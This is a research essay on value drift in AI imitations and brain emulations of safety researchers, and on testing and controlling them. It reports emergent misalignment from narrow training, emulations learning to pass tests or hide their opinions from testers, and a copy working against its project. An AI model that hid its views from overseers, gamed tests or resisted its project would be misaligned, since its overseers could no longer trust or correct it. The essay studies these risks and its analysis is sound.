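Researchers can see some of this inside the models. In 2025 a group that included Anthropic researchers described "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, extended the idea to whole characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles and compared the models' internal activity. It varied most along a scale from fantastical roles, such as ghosts and bards, to roles such as consultants and reviewers. The models' ordinary assistant character was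 near the consultant end.

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another AI as the user. The models stayed close to their assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Models further from the assistant character were also more likely to answer harmful requests. Limiting how far the models' internal activity could move away from that character cut harmful answers to one set of attacks by nearly 60 percent without lowering test scores.

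A model imitating a researcher has to stay out of its default assistant character. Coding, editing and technical questions keep a model close to that default, and they make up much of a researcher's day. Ordinary work might therefore make the copy less like the researcher and more like a polite assistant that knows a lot about her. This is a guess, because no model in these experiments was imitating a real person.

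These measurements don't show errors building up as in the eT² calculation. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message and much less on its earlier position. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in real work. They collected 57 long sessions of people using AI agents, mostly for programming, then inserted unrelated questions at various points in copies of each session. A model might deny having a favourite programming language in a fresh conversation but name Python, and explain why, partway through a session.

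When one session was replayed to 23 models, 17 of them shifted by at least 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all the sessions, the shift was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. A reminder of roughly 60 words mostly reversed it. Newer models varied widely. Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points, while GPT-6 hardly shifted.

The size of the shift is uncertain, because AI judges from different companies disagreed even about its average direction. Ding and colleagues also measured how the models talked rather than their values. They discarded each interrupted copy after one answer, so its reply could not affect the rest of the work. Errors can compound only if earlier replies affect later work, so the study can't show whether an imitator's errors would grow from week to week as it ran a project.

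### Narrow training, broad change

Developers can make a character less dependent on an instruction given much earlier by training the model on the person's own work. But training on a narrow task can also change how the model behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. When asked unrelated questions afterwards, the model sometimes praised tyrants or said AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions.

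The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was just as insecure, but providing it was now helpful. The model had apparently learned what sort of character would write the examples, as well as how to write them.

The records of a safety researcher could mislead a model in the same way. Someone who spends years finding flaws in safety proposals may write break-in code, deceptive prompts and detailed plans for escaping from a laboratory's controls. She may have explained her reasons only in meetings that nobody recorded. A model trained on the files alone would have to guess what kind of person produced them. A wrong guess would affect much more than the break-in code, and it would do so from the start, before any mistake had time to compound.

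## How could drift be detected and limited?

Measuring drift requires something to compare the copy with. This is fairly easy while the imitated researcher is alive, because she can answer a new question herself and engineers can compare her answer with the copy's. She should answer before seeing the copy's reasoning, which might persuade her. But she will also change as she gets older, so if the answers differ after five years, either she or the copy may have changed.

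An emulated researcher will probably have no living original, because scanning destroys the brain. The project would have only records from before the scan, the memories of people who knew her, and the emulation's first saved state. Forethought points out that people could use whole brain emulation to preserve a mind and ask it what it would think about future choices. Engineers could wake a first-day copy, tell it what the working copy now believes, and ask whether it approves, which comes close to asking what the original would have endorsed.

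However, a first-day copy contains every error made in the scan, so it can reveal only what went wrong afterwards. If the working copy changed its mind after three years of study, the first-day copy may also have to study for months to understand the reasons before it can judge them, and it could drift in the same way as it learns. A short briefing avoids this, but the working copy should not write it, since it would be defending its own change of mind.

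### Four ways to test a copy

Before the scan, the original researcher could spend several weeks making recorded choices. She might judge proofs, divide real money with strangers and decide whether to publish an embarrassing result. She would repeat some of the choices, because people do not always give the same answer twice. An accurate emulation would remember her answers and could repeat them even if it no longer cared about her reasons. Testers would need new questions of the same kind, which can reveal a change in the general pattern but not in any particular answer. The recordings would also miss whatever nobody thought to ask about, such as how she would behave with influence over governments.

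Engineers could also run the emulation many times from one saved state. Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, describes booting up the same person repeatedly to test them before giving them a carefully defined role. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Psychologists cannot test a living person this way. Engineers could, for example, offer a bribe to one copy and not to another that was identical until that moment.

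Repeated runs also show whether a preference has changed or is merely unsteady. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) draws this distinction for language models, which may consistently prefer a different research direction from the one the human authors chose, or may choose differently each time. An emulated researcher who rejects her original's favourite method in 95 runs out of 100 has a new opinion, but if she rejects it in 50, she may have no firm opinion, and perhaps the original had none either.

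Many runs can also reveal rare misconduct. If 3,000 independent runs of a situation produce no misconduct, testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. That estimate holds only for the situation they staged, and only if the emulation doesn't suspect a test. A researcher who has spent ten years finding flaws in safety proposals would suspect one. Slow drift is also expensive to test for, because a copy has to live through the time in which it might drift. At $8,000 per hour of the emulation's experience, a test lasting one year of that experience would cost about $70 million.

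People who knew the original researcher might notice changes that no questionnaire covers. Her sister might realise that the copy no longer admits mistakes. But friends and relatives mostly saw her in ordinary life, and few will have seen her refuse a bribe. They may also badly want the copy to be her. Brief conversations would be weak evidence, because friends who chatted by text with a colleague and his language-model copy could not reliably tell them apart.

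Researchers could test the method more directly in animals. They could teach a mouse a maze, preserve and emulate its brain, and check whether the emulation remembers the route. One participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggested a similar test using a worm's memory of learned foraging behavior. Sandberg proposed starting with an artificial network whose computation is already known. Engineers would convert it into simulated brain tissue, generate simulated scans, and check whether their methods could recover the original computation. This would expose mistakes in interpreting scans, but it would not reveal that an emulation lacked a necessary molecule if the simulated tissue lacked it too. The maze test, in turn, would not show whether an emulated person would stay honest under pressure.

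### How well do safety researchers agree?

Testing research judgment is even harder, because experts disagree about which research is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 proposals that a language model wrote in response to 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, discussed them in pairs, and then revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair. Random choices would match about 50 percent of the time.

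| Preferences compared | Number of comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 76 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% |
| Final benchmark of 92 pairs | 85 | 77% |

Agreement rose after discussion only among researchers who were by then strongly confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which such a researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. A stricter measure gives 83 percent agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

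The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts on 60 percent of the final pairs, and most of the others did about as well as chance. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Still, a project could not yet rely on a language model to detect that an emulated researcher's judgment was getting worse.

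How often human researchers agree with each other also limits what any test can show. Suppose every pair of proposals has a right answer and researchers make independent mistakes. If two researchers agree 77 percent of the time, each is right about 87 percent of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). If they agree 53 percent of the time, each is right only about 62 percent of the time, so a copy with perfect judgment would seem wrong on 38 percent of the questions. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and might have agreed more if they'd had longer to think. Some of their disagreements came from misreading, but others were about whether a technique would work.

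A project should compare the copy with the original researcher rather than with a panel of experts, who might mark down the unusual opinions she was chosen for. Suppose that when she is shown the same pair of proposals again, she makes the same choice 77 percent of the time, and that a faulty copy matches her choice 70 percent of the time. Testers would need about 240 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If every pair contained two new proposals, reading them at ten minutes each would take her 80 hours, and she would have to repeat much of that work to measure her consistency.

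### What it would cost to limit drift

The most direct protection is to reset the copies regularly. In Shulman's account, engineers test a saved emulation thoroughly, let copies of it work for a limited time, and replace them before their values can diverge. A company might adopt resets for profit alone, because every copy could start rested and at its most productive. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

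Resets erase what a researcher has learned. She could leave notes for later copies, but a copy that had drifted could also use notes to persuade its successors. Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the emulation has learned what a job requires, but each new snapshot keeps the drift along with the learning. Suppose faulty learning rules make her more cautious by 0.01 standard deviations a day. If engineers return her to the same snapshot every 30 days, the shift never exceeds 0.3 standard deviations. If they instead save a new snapshot every 30 days and continue from there, the shift reaches 10 standard deviations after 1,000 days, just as it would without resets.

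Engineers could try to limit drift by dividing a research programme among many copies that each run briefly, but somebody would still have to decide how the pieces fit together. If one long-running copy did that, the most important judgments would come from the copy with the most time to drift.

Simulating a varied world costs little compared with running the brain model, but each emulated colleague needs as much hardware as the researcher, so a team of five would cost about $200,000 for each hour of outside time. She could talk to living friends without extra hardware, but she would have to slow down to do so.

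Living colleagues could also check an emulated researcher's work. Suppose she works eight hours in each day she experiences, and a reviewer needs one hour to check those eight. At five times human speed, her work would take one reviewer five hours a day to check. At 100 times, it would take about 13 full-time reviewers. An imitated researcher could ask its original for help when unsure, but the original's time is also limited. Reviewers could instead check a random sample, which would catch frequent mistakes but might miss a rare, serious one.

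A panel helps only if its members make different mistakes. If three researchers are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Three copies of one researcher may all make the same mistakes, which would leave the majority right only 80 percent of the time. Emulations of different people would bring different values and experience, but each person would need a separate scan and would have to give up a biological life. A wrong learning rule in the shared emulation software could also shift the whole panel in one direction, so at least one member should be a living person.

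The panel should not need to be unanimous, because requiring unanimity would block nearly everything, good or bad. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared each of 60 model-written research proposals with one derived from a published paper. All three agreed on only 5 to 12 percent of the pairs, depending on the question. Judges picking at random between win, tie and loss would all agree 11 percent of the time.

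Engineers might instead try to correct an emulation that had drifted. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. It also describes an organisation in which unaltered emulations study how a change affects a few others before more adopt it. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* notes how easily someone could add neurons to one area of an emulated brain or make its neurons more excitable. But an easy change may not be precise, as the uneven effects of the antidepressant citalopram suggest. If engineers keep adjusting an emulation until she passes their tests, she may learn to pass without recovering the values the tests were meant to detect.

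Shulman expects commercial competition to favour changes that raise productivity, even at the risk of insanity or altered values. Resets could also preserve bad values. A dictator could use them to keep an army or police force of copies loyal, which Shulman warns could make the dictatorship permanent.

### Is a copied human easier to trust than an AI built from scratch?

Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI, and so thinks people could prepare many of the safety measures in advance. Sandberg similarly says that human minds usually fail in human ways. Supervisors have met people who are vain, exhausted or afraid of losing their jobs, but have much less experience of how an artificial mind might go wrong.

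Salamon adds that emulations could provide more time for safety work. If the leading country were four years ahead and its emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years. At five times human speed, which present-day hardware might allow, they would have 20. Salamon does not regard emulation as a stable end state, because emulated researchers could also design advanced AI faster than living researchers could.

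The 2026 analysis that compared faulty learning rules to years on a drug takes the opposite view. It argues that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put much more work into designing, aligning and testing the model. An early emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane". Testing AI would also take much less computing power, because the 20,000 processors needed for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model.

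Bostrom accepts that a good enough emulation could keep a person's beliefs, desires and personality, but he expects cruder methods to produce a distorted, "human-ish" mind first. Before that, brain research would probably help developers build AI that borrowed some of the brain's methods without copying anyone. Such an AI would be neither a familiar person nor a system designed to be safe.

The case for emulation is strongest where testing is impossible. If a copy is accurate, the original person's life is evidence of how the copy will behave in situations nobody has tested, and no language model has a comparable history. But testers would first have to establish that the copy is accurate, because a few distorted motives could make that evidence misleading. Engineers could record every simulated neuron, but they would have to learn which patterns mean that the emulation is hiding something.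 Researchers have a head start on such questions with language models, although Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, note that experts disagree about how feasible it is to interpret highly capable ones. On present evidence, an AI built from scratch is easier to test than an emulation, which would be easier to trust only after passing tests that nobody has yet developed.

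### Would the safety measures wrong the copy?

An emulated researcher might have experiences and interests. Bradley and Saad argue that trying to make such a being safe could easily involve mistreating her. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her for millions of subjective years, lets her think she has escaped, and erases her memory when she makes the wrong choice. They find ten possible wrongs in this story, and several involve measures that a project might use against drift.

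| Measure against drift | Possible wrong |
|---|---|
| Deleting a copy at a reset | Destroying a person |
| Staging a bribe or an escape | Deception |
| Watching her thoughts without telling her | Surveillance |
| Adjusting her motives after a bad result | Brainwashing |
| Testing her with grief or exclusion | Suffering |
| Keeping her in a closed simulation | Confinement |

Bradley and Saad argue for delaying the creation of such beings until someone has answered these objections, though they do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. They reject several quick answers. Giving Emma a great deal of pleasure would not cancel the wrongs, just as being generous does not entitle a colleague to punch someone in the nose. A company also cannot easily excuse harsh methods by saying that its rivals would be worse, because if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

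Consent is a better answer for an emulated researcher than for Emma, because a volunteer could study the resets and staged tests before her scan and accept them, whereas Emma could not agree to the process that formed her mind. Some people would not regard deletion as death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought that the person dies. However, choosing only volunteers who are relaxed about deletion would narrow the pool of originals again, and a copy might withdraw consent when she faced deletion herself.

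The project could store retired copies instead of deleting them. At $20 a terabyte per month, storing a copy of one to three petabytes would cost $20,000 to $60,000 a month, about as much as running it for 30 to 90 minutes. Bradley and Saad ask what would eventually happen to all these backups. Storage only postpones that question, but it would allow the copies to be woken later.

Mistreatment could also cause the drift that these measures are meant to prevent. Bradley and Saad's fictional Emma at first becomes unaligned when she suffers exclusion, betrayal or bereavement, and the company alters her until this mostly stops. Her story is not evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. A researcher who discovers that her supervisors faked a friend's death has good reason to distrust them. She may start to hide her opinions, which would make every later test less informative. A reset would remove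 the memory, but she might work out from the project's published methods what had probably happened.

The copy's anger might not count as drift. If the original were told the same facts, she might agree that the copy was right to stop cooperating. In that case, the copy would have kept the original's values and would still be working against the project.
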